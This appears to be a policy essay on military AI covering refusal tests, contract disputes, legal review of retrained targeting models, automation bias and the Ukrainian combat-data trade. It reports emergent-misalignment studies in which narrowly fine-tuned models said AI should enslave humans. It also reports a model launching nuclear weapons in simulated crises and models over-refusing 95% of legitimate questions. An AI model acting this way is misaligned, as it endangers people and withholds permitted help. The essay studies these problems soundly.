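A refusal can also do less harm than a wrong answer. A soldier who is refused turns to a manual or another person, while a fluent but wrong answer about a dosage or an explosive gives no warning that it is wrong. The refusal test did not check whether the answers were correct.

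Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a staff officer who objects to drafting one can stop or delay it. A model that drafts whatever it is asked to removes that check. But refusals triggered by violent subject matter are a poor substitute for legal judgment. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' legitimate questions, yet it launched nuclear weapons in nearly all runs of one set of simulated crises. The test contains only questions its makers consider legitimate, so a model that would help plan a massacre could still get a perfect score.

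### Who decides how the model behaves

A supplier can limit military use of a model by contract or through training. In its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and later designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

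Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded from the dispute that a single company shouldn't control the military's rules and policies. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, see the dispute as another sign of how much Silicon Valley shapes the conduct of war, although newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control.

A model can still refuse requests under a contract without restrictions. In a document from early 2026, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The document expanded one of four contracts from July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to build military prototypes (Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

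OpenAI says the clause was in a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. Some doubt remains because The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer also confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

The request makes sense given the refusal test, whichever version is final. OpenAI's public models refused more of the veterans' questions than almost any other models, so replacing Claude with one of them could have a far larger effect on which questions staff officers get answered than EdgeRunner's fine-tuning did. The refusal rates of the versions the Pentagon uses are not public.

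### Narrow training with wide effects

Research outside the military shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change behavior far beyond it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model did so about 6% of the time.

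A copy trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one trained on the same flawed code after the team rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and its implied purpose seems to matter. A copy trained to comply with harmful requests did so much more often, but it rarely gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

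In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. The effect may be easy to reverse, because Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior.

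These experiments matter for military fine-tuning because developers' published tests would probably miss such a change. Park's and FitzGerald's teams tested military knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction-following. Refusal rates might not reveal it either, since Betley's model still refused most openly harmful requests.

But a field manual differs from code with a hidden flaw because it describes violence openly, for a stated purpose, and often includes rules of restraint. In this respect it is closer to the security-class examples, which did not cause the effect. Park's team also mixed in large amounts of general data, while Betley's team fine-tuned its model on flawed code alone.

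Operational records might be riskier to train on than manuals. A report that conceals what happened, as the Israeli battalion's list of dead "terrorists" reportedly did, resembles the flawed code more than doctrine does. A model trained on many such reports might become more deceptive in general. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with invented reports.

### The missing test

No published study appears to test the same model before and after military fine-tuning for changes in escalation, deference to orders or respect for the law of war. EdgeRunner's refusal figures come closest, but they measure only whether a model answers.

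A test of legal restraint would need pairs of requests on the same subject, one lawful and one unlawful, such as planning a strike on a barracks and planning one on a hospital full of patients. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 lawful requests and 95 of 100 unlawful ones, and after fine-tuning it refuses 30 of each. It has become more useful but no better at telling the two apart. If it instead refused 5 lawful requests and 90 unlawful ones after fine-tuning, it would be more useful and far better at telling them apart, though slightly less strict about unlawful requests than before. Counting only refusals of lawful requests would make the second result look just slightly better, by 25 points, and would miss the 60 additional unlawful requests accepted in the first.

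Testing for deference requires a different design, in which a simulated commander repeats an unlawful order, claims higher authority or says that lawyers have approved the order. Developers could run both tests on the original model and on a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of non-military text, to separate the effect of military content from that of further training in general. EdgeRunner and Scale AI have the models to do this, and Park's team plans to release its own model to researchers on request.

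## Testing and legal review of models retrained during a war

A before-and-after comparison is hardest when a new version of the model arrives every few days. Ukraine's defense ministry, for example, adds footage to its training set daily. Weapons testing developed around products such as shells and missiles, for which an army could test a sample, approve the design and buy thousands of copies. A retrained model, by contrast, may run on the same drone under the same name as its predecessor and still produce different outputs from the same images.

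Even if an army stops retraining a model once it passes its test, conditions can change beyond what the test covered. A model tested in summer will be used in snow in winter, and the enemy may paint stripes on its trucks. The army then has to choose between keeping the tested model and switching to a newer one that suits the conditions but has had less testing.

### When the Pentagon requires a new review

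The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles.

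The directive requires new approval for a modified version if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the approval. The directive does not define "substantially," and retraining alone doesn't determine whether new approval is needed. Adding images of T-72s in snow would probably fall within an approval that already covered T-72s in winter, while teaching the model to attack minivans would change the target set. Striped paint on enemy vehicles would be a new countermeasure, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the difference is substantial. An army that moved an unchanged model from open farmland to jungle might also need a new approval.

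Small updates can also add up. Suppose each weekly update changes the model's answer on a random 1% of images. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the answer will have changed at least once on about 41% of images (1 − 0.99⁵²). The directive compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved, so on a plain reading the relevant comparison is with the approved version, not last week's. A program office that checks each update only against the one before it could miss the accumulated change.

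The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive includes in this category terminal guidance and functions that find, rank or suggest targets, as long as the operator makes the choice. Under these definitions, most targeting models now in use would not require the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right, because people still read the definition as referring to the drone or munition. The review would then cover software that acts by itself, but a program that only recommends targets would presumably remain semi-autonomous.

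The directive still requires testing for semi-autonomous weapons. After the first operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing, with automated tools where feasible, to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive therefore provides for changes to models, but it doesn't specify how much testing a weekly update needs. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

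Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review.

The rules are also changing. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, so the 2023 provisions may no longer be current. Yearly reviews would help the directive keep up with the technology in general, but a model retrained weekly would still go through about 50 versions between reviews.

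### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The state must do this when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but a Pentagon directive requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

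The article does not mention software or say when a modified weapon becomes a new one. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that states should review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. Applied literally, a model retrained every week would need a legal review every week. Lawyers could do this quickly if they only had to confirm that the targets and conditions of use had stayed the same. But the law also prohibits weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective, and whether a model meets that standard depends on how often it is wrong. A lawyer who approves an update without new error figures is relying on figures for the model as it was before the update.

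An army could make legal review of retrained models workable by approving a range of changes in advance. The approval could list the target classes, the terrain and seasons, the minimum score for each, and the version to restore if an update falls short. An update within those limits would need only the agreed tests, while one outside them would need another legal review. Since 2022, US law has similarly let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for later changes to a medical device, which the maker can then carry out without applying again. Setting the limits would be harder for an army, because its enemy is trying to create conditions the approval doesn't cover.

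### What an error-free test can show

The calculation that limited the printed pattern's success rate after 21 failures also applies to a test without errors. After *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without an error, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

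Ukraine's Avengers software processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. A tester could treat each stream as one trial and count it as an error if the software makes a specified serious mistake anywhere in it.

| Streams tested without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad streams per month still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
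| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

People would have to check every stream for three months to complete the last test. If developers replace the model weekly, only about 23,000 streams arrive during each version's lifetime. Even if people checked all of them and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on bad streams would be about 0.013%, or 13 a month, and they would finish just as the next version replaced the model.

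The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred frames from one flight are closer to one trial than to 300. Results from 300 flights over snow-free fields cannot be used to put an upper limit on the model's error rate in snow.

The trials also have to include cases where the system could make the error being tested for. If the concern is that a model will flag ambulances as military trucks, only encounters with ambulances count. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a test on 300 vehicles will probably contain none, and collecting 300 ambulances would take about 300,000 vehicles. Developers can search the archive for ambulances or film some on purpose, which takes much less effort than waiting for them to appear, but the ambulances collected this way may all look alike.

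Much of the retesting can be automated. Once people have labeled a test set, such as the Avengers team's set of camouflaged and netted vehicles, a computer can run every new version on it in minutes. But developers see the results and keep the versions that pass. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. Versions trained on nearly the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but a perfect score still means less each time the team reuses the test. Keeping some labeled footage that the developers never see would help.

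### An update that helped in the air and hurt on the ground

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, show how an average can hide the effects of retraining. They asked whether an army could manage with publicly available detectors and civilian data. Their test set, from the European Defence Fund project STORE, contained 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 10,683 people and vehicles labeled. The vehicles included tanks, howitzers and ordinary cars. Only the project's partners have the footage, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

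The team tested eight families of detectors, first as published and then after further training on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images from Chinese cities. The main measure was mean average precision, the same 0-to-100 score as in the camouflage tests. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the annotator's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

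The best score was 29.3, from an unmodified version of a detector called RT-DETR. The task was also easier than real targeting, because the models only had to distinguish people from vehicles and never had to tell a tank from a van. A smaller version of RT-DETR gave the most instructive result:

| RT-DETR, smaller version | All footage | Filmed from the air | Filmed from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
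| As published | 27.1 | 17.5 | 26.9 |
| After training on civilian drone images | 26.7 | 27.1 | 18.9 |

(The model's detections are ranked together for the first column, so it is not an average of the other two.)

The update made the model much better for a drone and much worse for a ground vehicle, but the overall score fell by only 0.4 points. A tester who looked only at that score would conclude that the update had changed almost nothing. All the detectors in the team's main comparison showed the same pattern. YOLO11's score on footage filmed from the ground, for example, fell from 26.7 to 10.6.

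Results were worse still on a stricter measure that requires closer agreement between the boxes. No model reached 10 on it for small objects filmed from the air, which are what a reconnaissance drone mostly sees. But that measure can also penalize differences that would hardly matter to a commander. For example, some annotators' boxes included a tank's gun barrel, which the model's boxes left out. If the hull is 7 meters long and the barrel adds 2.5, a box around the hull alone overlaps the full box by about 74%, which passes a 50% threshold but fails a 75% one.

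All the aerial footage came from one site in France and all the ground footage from a snowy one in Norway, so any difference between their scores could come from the camera's position, the location, or both. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training data is still crucial. Their results are good evidence that civilian data is not enough, but the researchers did not train a detector on military footage to measure how much it would help.

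### Searching for the conditions that cause errors

Testers can report separate scores for air and ground because they already know to make that distinction. A model may also fail under conditions that nobody thought to separate, and finding these usually means looking through its errors by hand. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Dutch research organization TNO tried to automate the search.

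Researchers first gave 289 images from three public videos from Ukraine to a classifier with no special training on military vehicles. It correctly classified 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. Its overall accuracy of about 78% obscures the poor result on the second video, which was of low quality. Three videos are enough to show that accuracy varies greatly between recordings, but too few to show how often an army will encounter one as difficult as the second. The high scores may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the videos were public and may have been in its original training data.

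To find such weak spots, the team used a vision-language model, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers so that similar content ends up close together. For an image *x* of a vehicle in class *c*, they calculated

remainder = *e*(*x*) − average of *e* over class *c*,

where *e*(*x*) is the image's list of numbers. Subtracting the class average should remove most of what the images of one vehicle type have in common and leave the surroundings. Software then grouped similar remainders, and a second model described each group in up to five words. A tester could read the descriptions and see in which surroundings the classifier did badly.

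The method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs. When the team added artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars to the photographs, a dog-breed classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, and the method sorted the images into three groups that largely matched the type of damage. On undamaged photographs, it left 53% of the images ungrouped. It did find one group of 14 images, with cluttered backgrounds and blur, on which accuracy was only 71%, but this may be chance. A classifier that was 90% accurate on such images would still do that badly about 4% of the time, and the team had nine groups in which this could happen.

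On the Ukrainian images, the groups mostly matched the three videos. One group came almost entirely from the second video, and accuracy on it was 44%, so the method isolated the failure. But a tester could have found the same failure by sorting the images by file name, and the description ("silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting") left out the poor picture quality. When the team combined 2,197 images from three military collections, most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection.

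Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons. Military vehicles are rare in the training data of vision-language models, and they tend to appear in the same few settings, so the average for "tank" may already include some features of mud and forest. Subtracting that average would then remove part of the background that the method is supposed to find. The radar networks that learned the field along with the vehicle had a related problem.

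The team also used the same vision-language model to classify the Ukrainian vehicles and to group the images. If the model can't detect some difference between two images, it may misclassify one of them, and the grouping may then not show the tester why. Using a different model for the grouping might help, although two models trained on similar internet data could share the weakness. The team concludes that the method is not ready to replace human testers but could help them decide where to look first.

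An army could also run the old and new versions side by side on live video and act only on the old one's output. At 100,000 streams a month, one day provides about 3,300. If the versions disagree on 2% of them, analysts have 66 streams to examine, which a small team could do in a morning. They would find most of the mistakes that the update introduced or corrected, but would miss any that both versions make.

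### The operator as the last check

Having a person approve every strike protects against a model's errors only if that person catches them. Armies often cite this safeguard when people doubt a model's accuracy. Suppose a model produces 1,000 false alarms a month, and an operator viewing the video without the model's advice would reject 95% of them, letting 50 through. If seeing the model's box on the screen lowers the rejection rate to 70%, the operator would let 300 through.

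Experiments show that computer advice can have this kind of effect. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually reliable but failed to announce a few events that the gauges clearly showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for students who had it. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid had made students worse at noticing the events it missed.

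Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to targeting. Participants identified military aircraft in pictures and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and more confident descriptions of the adviser also affected how people used the advice.

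Michael Horowitz had led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive requires training for operators, but the study's result suggests that a short course might take soldiers from distrust to overconfidence. This is an inference, because the experiment compared different people and did not test the same people before and after training.

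Neither experiment used trained military analysts, who might be more careful because they know the equipment and the stakes, or less careful because they work long shifts under pressure to approve targets. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had superiors demanding more targets, a pressure that students in a laboratory don't face.

Operators learn from experience when to distrust a model, and retraining can make that knowledge out of date. An operator may know, for example, that the software mistakes haystacks for trucks at dusk. If an update fixes that error but starts mistaking tractors for trucks, the operator will keep checking for haystacks and accept the tractors labeled as trucks. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran experiments in which people decided whether to accept a computer's recommendations. They found that an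 update that made the computer more accurate could make the person and computer together less accurate, if the new errors came where the person had learned to trust it. Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors more heavily than old ones during training, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

An army could test its operators the same way it tests its models, by slipping known false alarms into their normal work. If the operators rejected all of 300 varied examples, the upper bound on their error rate would be about 1%. They would have to retake the test after a major update to the model, because its false alarms would look different.

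### How much human control is enough

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch doubt that testing and human approval can make up for an unpredictable weapon. In 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It wants limits on the rest, including on where and for how long they can operate. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty to prohibit weapons without meaningful human control. Frequent retraining strengthens their argument about predictability, because a commander's experience with last month's model is a poor guide to how this month's will behave. The argument is weaker for a model that only follows a truck the pilot has already chosen, because a person has made the most important judgment.

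Defense ministries mostly reply that people remain in charge. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. The directive does not support the first claim. CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive did not require a human in the loop or use that phrase, and the same is true of the revised text. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without an operator.

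Supporters of faster adoption add that waiting has drawbacks. CSIS argues in its 2026 study that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones and that the United States can't match this by deliberating. It recommends experimenting in training exercises and systematically evaluating where the software fails. Exercises can safely expose errors, but they can't reproduce everything an enemy would do, and a model that passes them will need retraining once the fighting starts.

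Congress may make some of these rules law. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene in or stop a system. The draft would give the main testing role to the Pentagon's operational test office, though the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The bill was apparently not final in late October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add strong rules to it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

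The Senate draft would also make the Pentagon keep records of how systems selected targets, and a central collection of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If that collection included the false alarms that operators rejected, developers could use some of them to train the next version and others to test it.

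## Combat data shared, licensed and sold in 2026

Armies used to train targeting models mainly on their own recordings. In 2026 Ukraine let domestic companies, and then allies, train models on its combat footage. An American company began selling another large collection of Ukrainian drone video, and Russia announced a training platform for its own developers. A British drone may soon carry a model trained on Ukrainian combat footage that its engineers may never have seen.

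### From the Dataroom to Denmark

In January, Brave1 and Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies train and test models on military recordings. It started with aerial threats, mainly Shahed-type attack drones. Foreign companies could not use it because the data was too sensitive, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). More than 100 Ukrainian companies have since gained access, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence). They work with ordinary and thermal images of flying targets in different weather and light, partly to build interceptor drones.

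A Shahed drone is a convenient target for a model to learn. It carries no crew, annotators can usually agree on what it is, and a false alarm is more likely to waste an interceptor than to kill a bystander.

Later agreements also cover tanks, artillery and infantry. Within days of becoming defense minister in January, Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine would build a system for allies to train software on its data, The Decoder reported. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that he opened the offer on March 12. Cabinet Resolution No. 310, adopted the same month, sets the terms. In April, Ukraine announced that German partners would get data from DELTA, the military's digital map, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

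In June, Enabled Intelligence, which also holds the $708 million US labeling contract, added its half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video to EView, its library of training data. The supplier is a private company, although RBC-Ukraine's headline, *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026), credits Ukraine. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the company offers the collection to NATO and Ukrainian users. Hours of video are a poor measure of labeled data, because labeling just one frame for every ten seconds of this footage, at ten seconds per frame, would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people.

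Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform built around its 5 million labeled frames, opened to Ukrainian companies under license in August. Britain signed an agreement for access on August 24. Both governments called Britain the first foreign partner, which seems to contradict the German agreement. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but not access to the system in which it trains models. On September 25, Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that work without communications or satellite navigation.

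On October 12, Russia's defense ministry announced a similar service, which more than 40 organizations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, and its report doesn't include the amount of footage or any results. The ministry said the service's repository holds "processed" video from attack drones and other types of drones, which could mean the video has been labeled or only cut and sorted.

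In the newest agreement, Ukraine and Denmark signed a letter of intent on AI and data for defense, Singsit (2026) reported on November 19 in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*. A letter of intent usually sets out a plan and leaves the binding terms for later.

### Training inside the ministry's system

Under the ministry's terms, Ukraine's March offer is narrower than the direct access to footage that Ritters described. A developer submits its own code for training and testing a model to the ministry's platform, which runs the code on the footage. According to UNITED24 Media, the developer can take away the trained model but cannot copy or extract the data, and outside firms audit the platform's security every year. Livingstone reports that for British companies, the ministry also anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay.

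The arrangement protects Ukrainian soldiers, because raw footage can show where a gun stood, which roads a unit uses and how its pilots approach a target. A large collection would also show Russia which of its vehicles Ukrainian cameras tend to miss.

Requiring partners to train inside the system also protects Ukraine's bargaining position. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a country loses leverage once it hands over valuable data. Under this restriction, partners have to come back for newer footage, and Ukraine can withdraw its permission.

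Some information still leaves with the model. Suppose a detector that runs on a small drone takes up 20 megabytes and was trained on 5 million frames. That is four bytes per frame, while a compressed photograph takes tens of thousands, so the model cannot contain a copy of the archive. It could still memorize details of a few frames. If Russia recovered the model from a crashed drone, its engineers could also test which kinds of camouflage the model misses, without seeing the footage.

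Researchers have found many errors in training data by looking at the images. A developer who buys data but cannot view the images may learn that a model missed 30% of targets, but not whether the misses involved hidden guns, blurred frames or burned-out hulls mislabeled as tanks.

Code can replace some of this inspection. A developer could submit the radar researchers' test, which deletes the vehicles and measures how well a model does on the background alone. The platform would only need to return a score, and could also report separate scores for each season, altitude and vehicle type. The ministry's announced terms don't make clear whether it allows such tests. If the buyer has its own footage, it can test the finished model on that either way.

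### Why combat footage has a price

Steckler and Winter-Levy report that U.S. warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, at least 25 times what the Ukrainian video archive OCHI was adding daily in 2024. But the chief technology officer of the Navy's surface forces said that the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of this data and so cannot use it to train models. If the Navy kept 1%, it would have 1.5 terabytes a day, less than OCHI was adding.

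Most of that raw data probably shows empty sea, and keeping all of it would be wasteful. Labeled recordings of a real enemy are scarce, because a company can film its own trucks but can't make an enemy crew hide from it. An interviewee in The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* said that teaching a drone to fly into something takes "thousands and thousands of hours" of drones doing so. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that a private company could hardly build a data set as large and good as Avengers. The ministry has an interest in saying this because it licenses Avengers, but no private company is known to have built a comparable one.

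The United States and Israel also have combat footage, but Steckler and Winter-Levy consider it a poor substitute because most of it comes from overhead surveillance of much weaker opponents. Their argument is strongest for a war between two armies that each have tanks, jammers and thousands of drones. The American footage may be better for tracking a few people in a desert.

Britain is giving Ukraine mostly non-financial help in exchange for combat data. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, the UK government promises Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and companies. Around the same time, Britain allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information on British parts of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine could assemble it. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, describes this as part of the exchange for the data, but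 the British announcement mentions it only as a separate decision.

DroneXL reported that the United States had no agreement for access to Avengers Labs as of late August. However, the American company Palantir helped build the Dataroom, and another, Enabled Intelligence, sells its own collection.

### How quickly the data loses value

Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that battlefield data loses value as a war changes, but they expect Ukraine to keep its advantage because new footage arrives constantly. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defense companies, made the same point to Euromaidan Press, comparing Ukraine's data with the satellite images and mock-up targets that Western developers use. By contrast, MIT Technology Review Japan's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 article by Cory Alpert, says that drone data will long outlive the war and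 is becoming part of the AI that civilians use.

Both views can be right, because some things in the footage change faster than others. If the useful share of a data set halves every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is

useful share = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The half-lives below are invented to show how much they matter.

| What the model has to recognize | Assumed half-life | Useful after 1 year | Useful after 3 years |
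|---|---|---|---|
| The current paint and netting on trucks | 3 months | 6% | 0.02% |
| The types of drone in use | 1 year | 50% | 13% |
| The shape of a T-72 | 10 years | 93% | 81% |

A buyer who wants to recognize Russian tanks could train a model once and use it for years, but one who wants to find trucks under this month's camouflage needs new footage constantly, and the delay before release would make that footage much less useful. A ceasefire would stop the supply of new footage and leave Ukraine selling mostly data on things that change slowly, such as tanks.

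The ministry could measure the real rates by training one model on frames from 2023, testing it on footage from each later month and plotting the fall in accuracy for each type of target. No such curve is public, although a buyer could judge the value of a license better from one than from the size of the archive.

The dispute over whether simulation can replace combat data also lacks a direct test. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that synthetic data cannot reliably replace combat footage yet but is improving rapidly. Alpert emphasizes that war produces many exceptional situations that developers can hardly recreate under controlled conditions. That is plausible, since few developers would have thought to include details such as logs tied to a truck, and a simulation contains only what its makers thought of.

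Developers can also combine real and generated images. In the Dutch camouflage experiment, 14 pairs of images were enough to adapt an image generator to a type of camouflage it had drawn badly. If that result holds more widely, a buyer might need only a few hundred recent frames of each new disguise and could generate the rest with software. Large, old archives would then lose value, and small, recent samples would become more valuable. This is an inference from one small study.

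### Use outside Ukraine

Models are known to lose accuracy in unfamiliar places, as Project Maven's did in the Philippines. Nobody has published a test of this for models trained in Avengers Labs, so how much accuracy they would lose can only be inferred.

Models trained on Ukrainian data may lose only a little accuracy when the European partners use them. Germany, Britain and Denmark are preparing mainly for a possible war with Russia, in a climate fairly similar to Ukraine's and against the same vehicles. The Gulf would be harder. Steckler and Winter-Levy report that the United States and its Gulf partners have asked Kyiv for help against Iranian Shaheds. The drone looks much the same there, but a thermal camera above it would show it against hot sand instead of a cold field. The engine would stand out less, and a model that had learned to detect a bright spot on a dark background might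 miss it.

The first announced British use is further from combat, at a defense site where Britain will use buried fiber-optic cables as a sensor against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence." The Bristol company Sintela is developing the system. The government says the system uses Ukrainian data but doesn't specify which data. It probably comes from sensors other than cameras, because video of tanks would not help identify footsteps from a cable's signal.

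A person creeping toward a military position on the Ukrainian front is very likely an enemy, but someone moving the same way outside a British base is more likely to be a walker or a lawful protester. A model trained on Ukrainian data could detect both equally well and still badly mislead guards about the danger if it treated the movement as hostile in both places. It is unknown whether Sintela's system classifies people this way. The government says the technology could later protect airports, prisons and railways, where an even larger share of the people nearby would be harmless.

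### The same errors in several armies

Allies often treat agreement between their systems as confirmation. This is reasonable if the systems make different mistakes, but models trained on the same frames may make the same ones.

In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 objects are targets, and a detector finds 70% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Two armies could each run such a detector and act only when both flag the same object.

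| How the two detectors' errors are related | Targets both flag | False alarms both flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 25 | about 1 | 96% |
| Identical | 35 | about 100 | 26% |

The second detector removes nearly all the false alarms if the two detectors' errors are independent, and none if they are identical. Even when the errors are identical, a commander who sees two allied systems agree would probably feel more certain. Real pairs of models would fall between the two rows.

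Different models can pick up the same weakness from the same data. In Liezenga's main comparison, all the detectors got worse at footage from the ground after training on civilian drone images. We can only infer from such results that several armies will share errors through Avengers Labs, because no one has yet compared the models of two of its users.

Sharing the data would also benefit an enemy. A paint pattern that defeats one country's model might defeat others trained on the same data, so Russia would have more reason to look for one. Armies can reduce the risk by adding their own footage to the training data or by pairing the model with a different kind of sensor. Sharing also helps fix errors, because when the ministry corrects a label, every partner that retrains gets the correction.

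### Labels that buyers cannot trace

Livingstone and UNITED24 Media both document that outside developers cannot download the footage. The restriction would make it harder for them to correct their models' errors, though this is an inference. If a British model kept flagging wrecks as tanks, for example, its developers could not check for themselves how annotators had labeled wrecks in the training set. They would have to ask the ministry, which is fighting a war and has many other customers.

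An army might also buy a drone from a company that licensed the training data for its model from the ministry. The ministry's frames came from volunteers, private labeling firms and combat units. Alpert's article lists untraceable data among the main problems of this trade. This is also a legal problem for Britain, because its reviewers have to judge whether a new weapon can be aimed at a specific military target. If they can't inspect the labels, they have to rely on test results and on Ukraine's description of the data.

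Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI center, told UNITED24 Media that AI has to be explainable, so that a system can justify the course of action it proposes. This differs from transparency about how the training data was labeled. An explanation could show that a system flagged an object because it looks like a tank, and users might still not know whether the annotators had counted wrecks as tanks.

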